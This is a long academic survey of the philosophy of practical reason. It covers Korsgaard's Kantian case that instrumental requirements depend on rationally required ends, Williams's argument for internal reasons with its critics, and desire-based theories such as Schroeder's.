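In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard goes further than Hampton. She argues that there can be no requirement to take the means to our ends unless some ends are themselves required. If she is right, instrumentalism is incoherent, not just short of arguments.

Korsgaard first rejects two other explanations of the instrumental requirement's authority, one empiricist and one rationalist. She then argues from Kant's account of willing an end.

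### Ends that only conduct reveals

Empiricists, with Hume as Korsgaard's main example, think that a person's end is whatever she wants most, which raises the question of how to tell what that is. Korsgaard describes Howard, a man in his thirties who will not live past fifty unless he has a course of injections now. He has a horror of injections and refuses. It is natural to say that he is neglecting the means to a long life. But if a person's conduct settles what his ends are, Howard's end was to avoid injections, and he took effective means to it.

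Howard would satisfy the requirement whatever he did, so it could not guide him. This is why *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* concludes that empiricists can't explain how anyone follows the instrumental principle.

An empiricist might answer that Howard wants to live more than he wants to avoid needles, as he would say when calm, and that fear overcame him this morning. Korsgaard replies that the empiricist must then say Howard *ought* to act on the calm desire rather than the fear. That is a principle about which ends to pursue, and instrumentalists deny that such principles exist.

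This reply is less effective if we start from intentions. Suppose Howard intends to be alive at sixty and believes he will be only if he decides now to have the injections, but he doesn't decide to have them. He is incoherent, and we can see this without ranking his desires or saying which attitude he should change. Korsgaard could say that an empiricist isn't entitled to treat intention as anything more than the strongest desire. That may be true of Hume, but modern instrumentalists can borrow Bratman's theory, on which intentions differ from desires in their role in planning. So we do not yet need a principle about ends to explain how people can violate a means-end requirement.

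### Facts about what we ought to do

Rationalists such as Samuel Clarke think it is simply a fact that people ought to take the means to their ends. Korsgaard objects that this does not explain how the fact could move anyone or why it binds us. One form of her objection is the regress that starts when Ruth asks why she should apply the fact to her own case.

Korsgaard (2009), in *The Activity of Reason*, raises a different objection to realism. Human beings need reasons because we can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. According to realists, we then find reasons that already exist and already have weights by which we can compare them. Korsgaard thinks this would be remarkable luck. On her own account, the impulses and perceptions that would simply have caused us to act if we were not self-conscious become reasons when we endorse them.

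Realists can deny that luck is involved. Animals with eyes find things to see only because eyes developed where there was light. It is doubtful that a similar explanation is available for reasons. According to *Practical Nihilism*, Sharon Street thinks natural selection would not have made us sensitive to normative facts as realists conceive them. Even so, Korsgaard's complaint shows only that realists have left something unexplained.

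### Willing the end

Korsgaard's own explanation begins with Kant's claim in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means within his power, so far as reason has decisive influence on what he does. Kant calls this analytic, meaning that it follows from what willing is. Ruth can want to be in York just by finding the prospect attractive, but to *will* it she must set herself to bring it about. She can't coherently think of herself as the cause of her being in York while she does nothing that would get her there.

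This account has to allow that someone can will an end and fail to will the means, which would be impossible if willing the end simply included willing the means. Korsgaard answers that to will an end is to commit oneself to it, or to give oneself a law. People can fall short of their commitments, and they then fail by a standard they set for themselves.

In her later paper, Korsgaard compares willing with believing. To believe something is to commit oneself to relying on it in reasoning, accepting what follows from it and acting as if it were true. A person can do this badly, by wavering or not following through, and still believe it. Similarly, if Ruth stays in bed, she may still will to be in York, but badly.

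This is an attractive account of what is wrong with Ruth. It also explains why she would have done nothing wrong if she had merely wanted to be in York.

Korsgaard's account may not be Kant's. In *The normative source of Kantian hypothetical imperatives*, Kong objects that Korsgaard gives hypothetical and categorical imperatives the same source, the agent's own lawgiving. Kant treats hypothetical imperatives as analytic and the categorical imperative as synthetic, meaning that the categorical imperative does not follow from the concept of willing alone. Kong argues that Korsgaard's reading makes this division incoherent and confuses the norms of means-end reasoning with those of morality, so that pure practical reason loses some of its distinct authority to criticise how people choose means.

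On Kong's own reading of Kant, hypothetical imperatives rest on theoretical knowledge and practical efficiency. Ruth would then need only an end and a timetable. If Kong is right, Korsgaard's argument could still be sound, but she could not rely on Kant's authority for the claim that means require rational ends.

### Choosing what one does not endorse

For Korsgaard, committing oneself to an end includes seeing it as something one has reason to pursue. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, argues that people can commit themselves to an end without endorsing it in this way. He imagines resolving, in a spiteful mood, to burn all his roommate's books. He doesn't think this is the best thing to do, and may not think there is anything good about it at all. But if he forgot the cookbooks in the kitchen, he would still fail by the standard his plan sets.

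People can also be very good at pursuing ends they disapprove of. Someone who decides, against her better judgment, to buy a bottle of rum at midnight may track down the one shop in town that is open. Wallace calls this cleverness and considers it a form of instrumental rationality. If she had decided to buy the rum but ignored the only open shop, she would have been incoherent in the same way as Ruth. So the means-end requirement seems to apply to her even though she doesn't endorse her end.

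Korsgaard considers a "heroic existentialist", who chooses an end without first thinking there is anything good about it. She argues that he must at least treat his choice as giving him a reason. To stick to his end when he is tired or distracted, he needs something to tell himself about why he is pursuing it, "something better, moreover, than the fact that this is what I wanted yesterday."

Wallace answers that the book burner does have something better to say, which is that he has resolved to do it. His resolution needn't justify the act. People often carry on out of stubbornness or habit, as when they keep flipping through television channels long after it is clear that nothing worth watching is on.

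Wallace grants that endorsement helps people persist in their intentions. If he thinks he should spend Saturday in the office reading admissions files, he can't very well plan around staying home to watch the game, because he will be hoping not to stay home. A book burner who sees no merit in burning books will almost certainly stop when he gets interested in a football match on television. But short-term intentions can survive without endorsement, and the means-end requirement applies to them too.

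The comparison with belief is also weaker than Korsgaard needs. G. E. Moore noticed that it is paradoxical to say "It's raining, but I don't believe it." Saying "I ought to work, but I'm going to watch television" is not paradoxical. Wallace concludes that believing something involves accepting it as true, whereas choosing something does not involve accepting it as good.

Korsgaard has suggested elsewhere that people who act against their judgment are making an exception for the occasion. Wallace replies that either they think the exception is permissible, in which case they are not acting against their judgment, or they are knowingly violating a principle they accept. In the second case, choosing can't consist in accepting a principle in favour of what one does. This seems right, and it means that Korsgaard's account of commitment can explain the means-end requirement only if we remove endorsement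 from the account.

### From commitment to reasons for ends

The last step of the 1997 argument concerns what commits people to their ends. Suppose Ruth is permitted to stop willing to be in York whenever it becomes inconvenient. Then she can always meet the requirement to take the means or give up the end by doing only what she already feels like doing.

Korsgaard illustrates where this leads with Jeremy, a student who sits down to study for an exam but is restless and goes for a walk. He goes into a bookshop for a book he sees in the window, but before finding it he meets a friend and agrees to have a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home before the beer arrives, and by then he is in too much pain to study. Like the man who drops every end once he sees what it would take, Jeremy may never have been incoherent for long, but he hardly seems to be directing his own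 life. Korsgaard infers that a person who wills an end must think she has reason to hold to it, and so needs principles about which ends there is reason to pursue.

Korsgaard concludes that hypothetical imperatives depend on categorical ones, or at least on principles that direct us to certain ends, or at least on something that gives our ends normative standing. Her argument about commitment supports only the weakest of these claims. A desire-based theorist could accept that claim and say that Ruth has reason to go to York because she cares about the wedding. The heroic existentialist could also accept it and say that his own choice gives his end normative standing. Neither has to agree that reason requires any end of everyone, let alone that it requires morality. Korsgaard does argue for the categorical imperative, but mostly in other works and on further grounds.

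Kant may have thought that an end can have normative standing without any principle that assigns it. Pendlebury (2025), in *The Kantian's Desire*, points out that for Kant every finite rational being has its own happiness as an end by nature. On this reading, a person's happiness is a large end made up of smaller ones, which are the things she is inclined to pursue, so far as she can fit them together over a whole life. Pendlebury thinks the larger end is normative, even though no principle required her to adopt it, because she can know what her happiness would take and still not do it.

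Korsgaard rejects this part of Kant. She thinks that a will with a built-in end would not be free, because freedom means being able to choose one's ends. Pendlebury replies that people are free to choose their smaller ends, but that they could give up the built-in one only if they cared as little about their futures as nonrational animals do, which is not at all.

Kant also thinks that the moral law governs which little ends we may choose. But he seems undecided about whether there could be a being that used reason to pursue happiness and was not subject to the moral law. If such a being is possible, its ends have normative standing and it can be required to take the means to them, even though reason directs it only to its own happiness. A strict instrumentalist would still reject this conclusion, though it is much weaker than the one Korsgaard wants.

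Even the weakest version of Korsgaard's conclusion is open to doubt. On the wide-scope reading, Ruth can comply by giving up her end, but the requirement applies to her as long as she keeps it. Similarly, a chess club's rules bind its members even though any of them may resign.

In *The Activity of Reason*, Korsgaard objects that wide-scope requirements can't guide anyone's thinking. She imagines a recipe by a "wide-scoping chef". An ordinary recipe says to add salt after frying the tomatoes and mushrooms. The wide-scoping chef worries that the cook may have put in black olives by mistake, which would make salt a bad idea. So his recipe says only that the cook should either add salt or have already put in olives by mistake, and a cook couldn't follow that. Korsgaard thinks that requirements of reason, like recipes, have to tell us what to do next.

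She accepts what this implies about wicked ends. If Jo tells herself to use the cleaver, then in one sense she really ought to use it, even though she should have told herself something else.

The comparison is not quite fair, because a cook can't change what has already gone into the pan, whereas Ruth can still give up going to York. A cook could easily follow a recipe that said "add salt, unless you have decided against making this dish".

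Jeremy is a harder case, because he doesn't violate the wide-scope requirement. But an instrumentalist could add a rule against dropping an intention unless one has learned something new, such as that carrying it out will be harder than one thought or will get in the way of something else one wants. Jeremy's wandering would break this rule. The rule doesn't imply that studying is better than drinking beer, because it concerns only how people hold their ends. An instrumentalist who adopts it has to admit that practical rationality requires more than taking the means to one's ends, but can still deny that we can assess final ends by reason.

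### Whether agency is at stake

Korsgaard has a further reason for thinking that people can't treat their ends as lightly as Jeremy does. Walking, unlike a twitch or a slip on ice, comes from the person as a whole. In her view, rational principles unify a person, so that she can regard her movements as her own actions. If Ruth gave in to every impulse, her life would be a series of impulses with nobody directing it. So taking the means to one's ends is part of what it is to be an agent.

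Niko Kolodny and Robert Shaver object that only constant failure would threaten Ruth's agency. A person who never followed through on anything might not count as an agent, but Ruth can miss one train and still be an agent. So the threat to her agency doesn't explain why she must catch this train.

Korsgaard can answer that each failure is still a defect, just as a leaky roof is a defect in something that is still a house. That fits her view that people can believe and will things badly. But this answer also means that Ruth can fail without ceasing to be an agent, so Korsgaard still has to explain why Ruth should mind being a slightly defective agent for one morning.

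David Enoch pressed this question in 2006. He imagines someone who would be happy to be a "shmagent" instead, a being very like an agent but without the aims that Kantians think agents must have. Enoch allows that we may be unable to avoid being agents. But a person who couldn't get out of a game of chess could still ask whether he had any reason to try to win, and Enoch thinks we can ask the same about agency.

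A Kantian can reply that anyone who asks for a reason is already acting as an agent. Pendlebury's deeper reply is that, for a Kantian, the nature of the will makes anything a reason, so there can be no further reason to have a will of this kind. Anyone who demands one assumes without argument that reasons come from elsewhere.

This is a fair defence, but Hubin can use it too. If Kantians may stop at the nature of the will, they need some other reason to object to his stopping at what Ruth values.

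Elijah Millgram doubts that agency requires even means-end reasoning. Korsgaard argues that instrumentalism is not a stable position short of nihilism. Her argument assumes that nihilism is not an option, but in *Practical Nihilism* Millgram argues that it is. His evidence is that people are strikingly bad at finding means that work. For centuries, for example, doctors used treatments that did no good. Millgram suspects that they cared a great deal about curing their patients, but not enough about whether their treatments worked to find out.

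He thinks we are much the same. Surgeons used to inject medical cement into fractured bones in the spine without reliable research supporting it. When two carefully designed studies found the procedure no better than a placebo, spine surgeons at a conference said they had seen it relieve pain in patient after patient.

Much of this evidence concerns whether people's means were effective, rather than whether people took the means they believed in. A doctor who bled his patients met the means-end requirement, because he believed bleeding would cure them. Still, someone committed to an end would normally want to know whether her means work. If people rarely check and are still agents, agency needs less instrumental rationality than Korsgaard supposes. Perhaps even near-constant failure would not destroy agency.

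### Norms of valuing without required ends

Street, the critic of realism, accepts much of Korsgaard's picture but not her conclusion. Both are constructivists, who think that normative truths depend on the point of view of beings who value things. Street calls her version Humean. She thinks that some norms are part of valuing itself, including the norm of taking the means to what one values. If Ruth values being at the wedding but ignores the train that would get her there, she is making a mistake by her own standards. But Street doesn't think that the nature of valuing determines what Ruth should value.

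In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts must value her own humanity. Street finds the claim "if you are an agent, you must value your humanity" ambiguous. It could mean that agents have a reason to value their humanity that holds independently of anyone's point of view, but that is a realist claim, which constructivists can't use. Or it could be a conceptual truth, like "to be a parent, you must have a child," which gives a childless man no reason to have children. Similarly, someone who took nothing to be a reason would not be an agent, but that would not give him a reason to start.

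Kantians have a dilemma of their own for Street. She accepts that people have reason to take the necessary means to their ends, and some things are necessary means to any end. As Alan Gewirth pointed out, everyone who acts has to be alive to do it, even someone who intends to kill himself. So every agent seems to have a reason to want to be alive, whatever else she wants. If Street accepts such reasons, she accepts reasons that don't depend on anyone's particular desires, which is what Kantians wanted to establish. If she rejects them, she has to reject the instrumental principle, which her own theory relies on.

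Street can accept these reasons. The suicidal man needs to be alive only until he has finished, so his end gives him no reason to go on living afterwards. Instrumentalists can agree that being alive is useful to anyone who wants anything, because a means that everybody needs is still only a means. They deny that reason requires anyone to want something for its own sake, and Gewirth's point doesn't show that anyone must want life for its own sake or care whether other people live.

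## Williams on internal reasons and sound deliberation

Street ties people's reasons to what they value. Bernard Williams made the best-known case for such a tie in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), without relying on a theory of what it is to will or value something. He distinguishes two things people can mean when they say that someone has a reason to act. On the internal interpretation, the statement is true only if the action would serve some motive the person has, while on the external interpretation it can be true whatever the person's motives are. Williams argues that such statements are true only on the internal interpretation.

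### Correcting the simple model

Williams starts from the sub-Humean model, on which people have a reason to do something if and only if doing it would satisfy one of their desires. He tests it on the case of a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin. Williams finds it very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink the petrol, and thinks it more natural to say that he only thinks he has one. We might be drawn to say that he has a reason because, if he drank the petrol, his desire and his belief would explain what he did, just as they would if it were gin.

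Williams therefore holds that a desire gives a person no reason to act if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong to think that the action would satisfy it. The man's mistake fits either description. His desire to drink what is in the bottle depends on his false belief that it contains gin. His desire for gin doesn't depend on that belief, but drinking petrol won't satisfy it.

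People can also have reasons they don't know about. If there is real gin in the cupboard behind him, the man has a reason to open the cupboard. Williams adds that the unknown fact has to bear fairly closely on what the person is doing. Otherwise we should say only that he would have a reason if he knew. People can also be unaware of their own motives, but an unconscious wish may explain what someone does without giving him a reason to do it, because the connection between the wish and the action may be merely symbolic.

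### What deliberation can do

Williams calls a person's motives, taken together, the subjective motivational set, or S. He sometimes uses "desire" for anything in S, but warns that the word can mislead, because S also contains personal loyalties, patterns of emotional reaction, commitments to projects, and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways. None of these has to be selfish.

He is just as generous about deliberation. In his view, merely discovering that one thing would cause another is not yet practical reasoning. It becomes practical when someone concludes that she has reason to do something because it would be, say, the cheapest or most pleasant way of getting what she wants. Her other motives help to settle which way is best. Deliberation can take other forms as well:

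- Someone whose projects seem to compete may find that she can carry out both by doing them in the right order.
- If they really do conflict, she can consider which matters more to her. Williams adds that she need not be measuring both in the same units.
- Someone who wants an entertaining evening can work out what would make for one. She isn't looking for something that causes the entertainment, since an evening at the opera would *be* the entertainment.
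- Someone who imagines an outcome in detail may stop wanting it, or may start to want something new.

Williams sees no fixed boundary between deliberation and inspiration or even conversion. He is content with this vagueness, and thinks that if it is unclear where a person's deliberation could lead, it is also unclear what that person has reason to do.

Williams is therefore an instrumentalist only in a loose sense. Fehige had to say that Richardson's politician, who planned to exploit the homeless and ended up wanting to help them, had discovered what he already cared about. Williams can say that the politician's imagination gave him a new final end, and that he reached it by deliberating. Like instrumentalists, though, Williams thinks deliberation has to start from motives the person already has. *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action* (Sobel 2001) quotes his 1989 restatement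 of the view, that a person has a reason to do something only if he could reach the conclusion to do it "by a sound deliberative route" from his existing motivations.

Williams accepts that this has unwelcome results. Suppose a man needs medicine but says he has no interest in his health. We would normally still say he has a reason to take it, because we suspect that at some level he wants to be well. But if he really has no such wish, is not mistaken about anything, and could not acquire the wish by deliberating, then Williams says he has no internal reason to take the medicine.

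### Owen Wingrave

In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, and they believe family pride requires him to follow them. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams imagines the family saying that there is a reason for Owen to join. They would not take this back on learning that nothing in his subjective motivational set (S) could lead him to enlist, so they must mean it in the external sense.

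Williams's argument that they are wrong goes roughly as follows:

1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, he could enlist for that reason, and the reason would then help to explain why he did.
2. Only something that motivates Owen can explain his intentional actions.
3. An external reason statement is supposed to be true whatever motivates Owen, so its truth cannot by itself explain anything he does. He would have to come to believe it, and thereby acquire a new motive.
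4. He would have to acquire the motive *because* he came to believe the statement, and come to believe it because he was considering the matter correctly.
5. So the statement must imply that if Owen deliberated rationally he would come to be motivated to enlist, whatever motives he started with.
6. But Owen has no existing motive from which he could reach this new one by deliberating. If he had, he would have an *internal* reason to enlist.
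7. So the external reason statement is false.

The fourth step excludes cases in which Owen changes his mind in the wrong way. His family's stirring speeches might make him want to enlist and believe he has a reason to, but that wouldn't show that the belief was true.

An external theorist might answer that every rational person is disposed to do what he believes he has reason to do, and that this disposition could move Owen once he believed the statement. Williams replies that this only postpones the problem, because we can't learn what Owen would be believing, or how it could be true, from what he would do if he believed it.

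Williams has another explanation of what people like the Wingraves are doing. Someone who isn't moved as we think he should be may be cruel, selfish or imprudent, and it may be sensible to tell him so. But if we say he has an external reason, we suggest that he is being irrational, and Williams thinks this suggestion is "bluff". In a later example, which Brunero discusses in *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, a man is nasty to his wife and has no motive from which he could deliberate his way to being nicer. Williams concludes that there is no reason for him to be nicer.

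### What reason can do

Korsgaard replied to Williams in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986), more than ten years before the argument about willing ends. She distinguishes doubts about whether reason can motivate people from doubts about whether reason can guide what they pursue. Williams appears to argue from the first kind of doubt, but Korsgaard thinks he has already assumed the second. If reasoning could only discover facts and work out how to satisfy motives, it couldn't take Owen from his present motives to an unrelated one. But if there are principles of reason that require certain ends, a rational person would be able to act on those principles, and that capacity would belong to the person's S.

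Korsgaard also thinks that a reason need only motivate people insofar as they are rational. According to *Reason and Practical Regret*, she insists that "true irrationality" must be possible, so a fully informed person can have a reason and still be unmoved by it. Someone's indifference therefore doesn't show that he has no reason.

Williams later said that he had no basic disagreement with Korsgaard on this point. If she could show that everybody has a capacity that, properly exercised, would lead them to be moral, then they would all have an internal reason to be moral. He even counted Kant among those who think that all reasons are internal. This is a large concession, because it means that Williams's argument does not rule out rationalism about ends, as long as the rationalist says that sound deliberation would lead everyone to the required ends.

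Williams insists that the rationalist can't build morality into the idea of a rational deliberator without an argument. But he builds accurate information into that idea, which is why the man who mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink it. He justifies this by claiming that every rational deliberator has an interest in being correctly informed. Sobel objects that Williams gives no argument for this claim, and that it wouldn't help him if it were true. Even if every deliberator would rather look at great paintings than at poor imitations, it wouldn't follow that people deliberate soundly only in front of great paintings. Sobel doesn't deny that sound deliberation requires knowing the facts, only that a person's motives could make this so.

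Lillehammer (2000), in *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons*, turns this worry into a dilemma. If a person's desires determine which ways of deliberating are sound, then hopeless methods can be sound. For example, someone might endorse acting only on false beliefs, a principle nobody can apply because doing so requires true beliefs about which beliefs are false. But if the standards of sound deliberation don't depend on desires, then people have reasons to deliberate in some ways rather than others, regardless of what they want. Since deliberating is itself an action, these would be external reasons for action.

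The last step of the dilemma is doubtful. A proof in geometry is valid or invalid regardless of what anyone wants, but a person with no interest in geometry may have no reason to construct valid proofs. Similarly, Williams can say that some ways of deliberating are sound and deny that everyone has a reason to use them. But as with Hampton's argument, he can't then reject external reasons on the ground that no standard could hold independently of desires.

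### Conversion and upbringing

In *Might There Be External Reasons?* (1995), John McDowell accepts that Owen would have to come to see the matter correctly, but denies that he would have to do so by deliberating. A person who has been badly brought up may be unable to reason his way to caring about the right things, and may need something more like a conversion. Afterwards he can deliberate well, and he may see that he had a reason all along. On this view, the nasty husband has a reason to be kind if a virtuous person in his position would be moved to be kind, even if no argument could move him.

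In *外在理由与伦理生活*, a defence of external reasons, 王 (2024) holds that conversion is a psychological mechanism distinct from deliberation, and that the belief it produces can motivate someone without help from earlier motives. But Williams already grants that Owen would be motivated if he believed he had a reason to enlist. It is harder to tell a conversion that reveals reasons from one that merely changes what a person cares about, since people who join cults also feel that they now see things as they are.

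McDowell can answer that we tell the difference by using our best ethical judgment, since no neutral test is available. This answer is reasonable but will not persuade anyone who doubts that ethical judgments are about reasons that hold for everyone.

Williams objected instead that a statement about a person's reasons has to be about *that* person, not an improved version of him. A temperate man may have a reason to go to a wine tasting that a heavy drinker has good reason to avoid. This is true, but McDowell can allow for it. A virtuous adviser would take the drinker's weakness into account, and would still not conclude that the nasty husband's indifference removes his reason to be kind.

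### Criticising the nasty husband

T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that Williams concedes too much by letting us call the husband cruel and inconsiderate. According to Scanlon, this criticism already implies that the husband is failing to respond to reasons. If his wife's unhappiness gave him no reason to behave differently, it would be hard to see why ignoring it was a defect in him.

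Scanlon also denies that people who ignore a reason must be irrational. He calls people irrational only when they fail to follow their own judgments about reasons. An external theorist can therefore tell the husband that he has a reason to be kinder without accusing him of irrationality, so the statement need not be a bluff.

Scanlon seems right about irrationality, but Williams has a reply on the other point. Like Hume, he can say that we condemn cruelty because of what we value, and that the husband is no less cruel if he has no reason to stop. He can also explain why we talk to such people about reasons. Queloz (2024) reports in *Internalism from the Ethnographic Stance* that Miranda Fricker has developed Williams's suggestion that telling someone he has a reason may make it true. If the husband wants the speaker's respect, hearing that he has a reason to be kind may give him a motive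 to be kind, and so an internal reason. But a husband who doesn't care what others think of him would still have no reason to be kind.

### Whether rational people would agree

Michael Smith, who regards rationality as coherence, keeps the link between reasons and what people would want if they were fully rational. According to *Why Prefer a System of Desires*, he agrees with Williams that a fully rational person would have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, and deliberate correctly. Smith adds that correct deliberation includes making one's desires more coherent and unified. He thinks fully rational people would then converge on the same desires about what to do in any situation. If so, Owen and his family would agree about whether someone in Owen's position should enlist, and the nasty husband would want what a kind husband wants.

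It is hard to see what guarantees this. Lillehammer points out that Smith's process is the same for everyone and includes knowledge of all the relevant facts. Any disagreement left at the end would have to come from the attitudes people started with. Becoming more coherent might well bring together two people who both care about fairness but disagree about a tax. But a man who cares only about winning a feud could make his desires more coherent by giving up his last few scruples. Smith can say that such a man would not be fully rational, but then he needs a reason other than incoherence.

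### Reasons that deliberation would destroy

Another objection is that people have some reasons only because they are *not* deliberating well. Such cases expose a mistake that philosophers call the conditional fallacy. The mistake is to explain what is true of someone by what would be true if he were different, when making him different would change the thing we want to explain.

In a case from Robert Johnson, a man is convinced that he is James Bond. His delusion is an excellent reason to see a psychiatrist, but it seems unable to motivate him to go, because if he recognised it as a delusion he would no longer be convinced that he was Bond. Brunero notes that this case isn't conclusive, since a person might believe both that he is Bond and that he is deluded. A case from Schroeder avoids this difficulty. Nate loves surprise parties, but only if they really surprise him. One is waiting for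 him in the living room, which seems to be a reason for him to go in, but he loses that reason as soon as he learns of the party.

Defenders of Williams can deny that Nate has a reason to go in. Kieran Setiya suggests that the party is a reason for Nate to be glad if he goes in, not a reason to go in. Hille Paakkunainen argues that if there were decisive reasons of this kind, even the wisest and best-informed people could act as they ought to only by accident, which she finds hard to believe.

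Brunero replies that Nate ought to go into the living room, in the same sense of "ought" in which the man ought not to drink the petrol. An informed friend could say either. What people ought to do depends on their reasons for action, not on what they would be glad about. If the party is no reason for Nate to go in, it is hard to explain why he ought to. This seems a good reply, although it relies on a sense of "ought" that Nate could never use to decide what to do.

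Smith thinks we should ask what a fully rational Nate would want the actual Nate to do, rather than what he would do in his own situation. The better-informed Nate would want his ignorant self to walk through the door, and a sane counterpart of the deluded man would want him to see a psychiatrist. This fits our judgments but conflicts with the starting point of Williams's argument, that people must be able to act for the reasons they have. Nate can't go in *because* there is a surprise party. An internalist who adopts Smith's proposal can keep the link between reasons and desires, but has to give up Williams's argument for it.

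### Reading the argument again

Sobel doubts that the claim about explanation ever supported internalism. If it means only that the person acts for the reason in some possible situation, it is too easy to satisfy, since someone who doesn't care about counting blades of grass might come to care after radical brain surgery. If Williams adds that the person must come to be motivated by deliberating soundly from existing motives, the claim is the same as internalism and so can't support it.

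In *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* (2009), Finlay agrees that the usual reconstructions are weak. In some of them, Williams starts from the near-platitude that a reason would motivate an ideally rational person, but then has to assume that ideal rationality brings no motives of its own. In others, he starts from the claim that a reason would motivate anyone who deliberated soundly, which his opponents have no cause to accept. Finlay concludes that commentators have misread him, and offers a different argument:

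1. To believe that something is a reason for you to act is to believe that it explains why you would be motivated to act if you deliberated soundly.
2. You must be able to discover your reasons by deliberating, so you need evidence for this explanation.
3. An external reason would explain why you would be motivated regardless of your actual motivational set.
4. You could have no evidence for such an explanation, because what a person would do always depends on that person's psychology.

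On this reading, Owen would have to ignore everything he knows about himself and still work out that his family's traditions would move him. He can't reason that he would be moved if he *believed* the traditions were a reason, because he could conclude in the same way that anything at all was a reason to enlist.

Finlay traces the first premise to Donald Davidson, who in 1963 treated reasons that justify an action as reasons that explain it. Finlay thinks this premise is the weakest. Even if a reason is a kind of explanation, it may explain why an action would be good rather than why someone would do it. The coming rain explains why it would be good to take an umbrella, and we can know this without knowing whether the umbrella's owner minds getting wet. Finlay's version is better than the usual ones, but external theorists can reject its account of what reasons are.

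### What the concept is for

Queloz thinks it is a mistake to treat internalism as a test to apply when deciding what to do. A generous person thinks about what someone else needs, not about her own generosity. Williams called it "moral self-indulgence" to act mainly on one's image of oneself as having good motives. Someone who believes every human being deserves equal consideration doesn't need the further premise that he happens to care about equality. His concern shows in what he notices and what strikes him as important. Queloz compares motives to eyes, which make it possible to see but don't appear in the visual field.

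This reading fits badly with Finlay's. In his last book, Williams wrote that when people decide what to do, their motivational state is not primarily evidence for their conviction but "is expressed in that conviction". So even if Finlay is right about the 1979 paper, Williams did not later think of deciding mainly as gathering evidence about oneself.

For Queloz, the concept of an internal reason belongs to what Williams called the ethnographic stance. An anthropologist can learn to think as her hosts do, and to see what counts as a reason for them, without making their reasons her own. To do this she has to find out what they care about. We do something similar when we advise a friend by saying "If I were you". We can also take this stance towards ourselves, and notice that people with other motives live by different reasons.

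A person may lose confidence in her moral reasons once she sees that they depend on motives she might not have had. Queloz argues that Williams's later work answers this worry in some cases. For example, Williams tried to show that people can satisfy other motives they have anyway only if they value truthfulness for its own sake. Someone who understands this can go on being truthful without thinking about what truthfulness does for her.

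Brad Hooker feared that internalism would be impotent if people's motives didn't have to figure in their deliberation. Queloz accepts that internalism no longer rules out a reason just because the person thinks of it as independent of her motives. But it still implies that the nasty husband has no reason to be kind, and Queloz's account does little to help us decide whether Williams is right about that, since an anthropologist could understand the husband perfectly and still think he fails to see a reason he has.

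Kate Manne tries to close this gap by appealing to how people reason *with* one another. On her view, a reason for someone to act is a consideration that an ideal adviser would be apt to mention to her. An adviser who keeps pressing considerations that could never move the other person is trying to manage her rather than reason with her, so the only real reasons are those the person would come to recognise. Brunero replies that people also reason *about* one another, and that this practice uses the concept of a reason just as much. Two friends discussing whether a third should go to a certain university will list the pros and cons, including any he would never listen to.

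### Which ends internalism leaves open

Williams's view doesn't imply that people must pursue their own interests. In the list of questions that ends his paper, he says that rationality need not be purely egoistic or purely a matter of means and ends. He denies only that an action can be rational for someone if it is unrelated to that person's existing motivations. He doubts that we can generally show people who care only about themselves to be irrational, and remarks that irrationality is not usually what is wrong with them.

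Internalism also doesn't settle where sound deliberation leads. If it could lead everyone to the same ends from any starting point, as Smith hopes and Kantians believe, everyone would have reason to pursue those ends. Otherwise, people's reasons will vary with what they care about now. Williams expected reasons to vary, but his argument against external reasons doesn't prove that they do.

Internalism also does not imply that desires are the *source* of reasons. In the form Williams later preferred, it states only a necessary condition. The madman has no reason to press the button unless a sound deliberative route leads from his motives to pressing it, but the existence of such a route does not guarantee that he has a reason. A value-based theorist could accept this condition and say that the value of an end gives people reason to pursue it provided that they could come to care about it by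 deliberating. To get a desire-based theory, we have to add that people's desires *make* something a reason for them.

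## Theories that base reasons on desires, and the charge that they yield too few

If reasons are based on desires, we still need to know which desires count, when an action serves a desire, and how much the resulting reason weighs. Critics attack desire-based theories on all these points. They object that these theories imply that people have reasons to do absurd things, and also that some people have no reason to avoid cruelty or their own future pain.

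### Which desires count

If every actual desire provided a reason, a man who wanted to drink a bottle of petrol because he mistook it for gin would have a reason to drink it. Most desire-based theorists therefore hold that only informed desires provide reasons.

Phan (2008), in *Are There Internal Reasons?*, asks why a person's reasons should depend on what they would want if they knew more, rather than on what they would want if they had been born a century earlier, or on what their president wants. David Enoch had raised a similar worry in 2005. Better light helps us read a clock because the clock shows a certain time whether or not we can see it. If nothing is worth wanting apart from our wanting it, it is less clear what better information could help us discover.

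In *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, Sobel (2011) answers that an informed desire is more fully a desire for its object as it really is. The man with the bottle wants the petrol only as he falsely imagines it. This seems a good answer because it explains why mistakes matter without assuming that the facts reveal what is worth wanting.

Other theorists ask what an idealised version of the person would want for the actual one. In Peter Railton's 1986 example, a traveller called Lonnie feels wretched and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Railton was explaining what is good for a person, but the same approach can explain reasons. Smith uses it that way when he asks what a better-informed Nate would want the actual Nate to do about the surprise party.

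An ideal adviser of this kind has to care about the person he advises. Someone who knew what far better lives were like might think the actual person's life hardly worth continuing, or might take no interest in it. Railton's adviser therefore considers what to want assuming he will be in the actual person's place. Stipulating that the adviser is wise and kind would be simpler, but it would rely on a standard for what to want, and desire-based theorists say they can do without one.

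### Ronnie and Bradley

Schroeder gave the most detailed recent theory of this kind in his book *Slaves of the Passions* (2007). In his example, the dancing at tonight's party is a reason for Ronnie to go, but not for Bradley, who can't stand dancing. Schroeder says in *Précis of Slaves of the Passions* (2010) that the difference must come from something in their psychologies. A Humean theory, he says, explains every other reason in the same way as Ronnie's.

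His own analysis is that a fact R is a reason for a person X to do A if and only if there is some p such that:

1. X has a desire whose object is p.
2. R helps to explain why X's doing A would promote p.

An action promotes p if it makes p more likely than it would be if the person did nothing. In Ronnie's case, p is that he dances, A is going to the party, and R is that there will be dancing there. Going makes him more likely to dance, and the fact that there will be dancing helps explain why. Bradley has no desire that going would promote in this way. If he wants an evening without dancing, the same fact is a reason for him to stay home.

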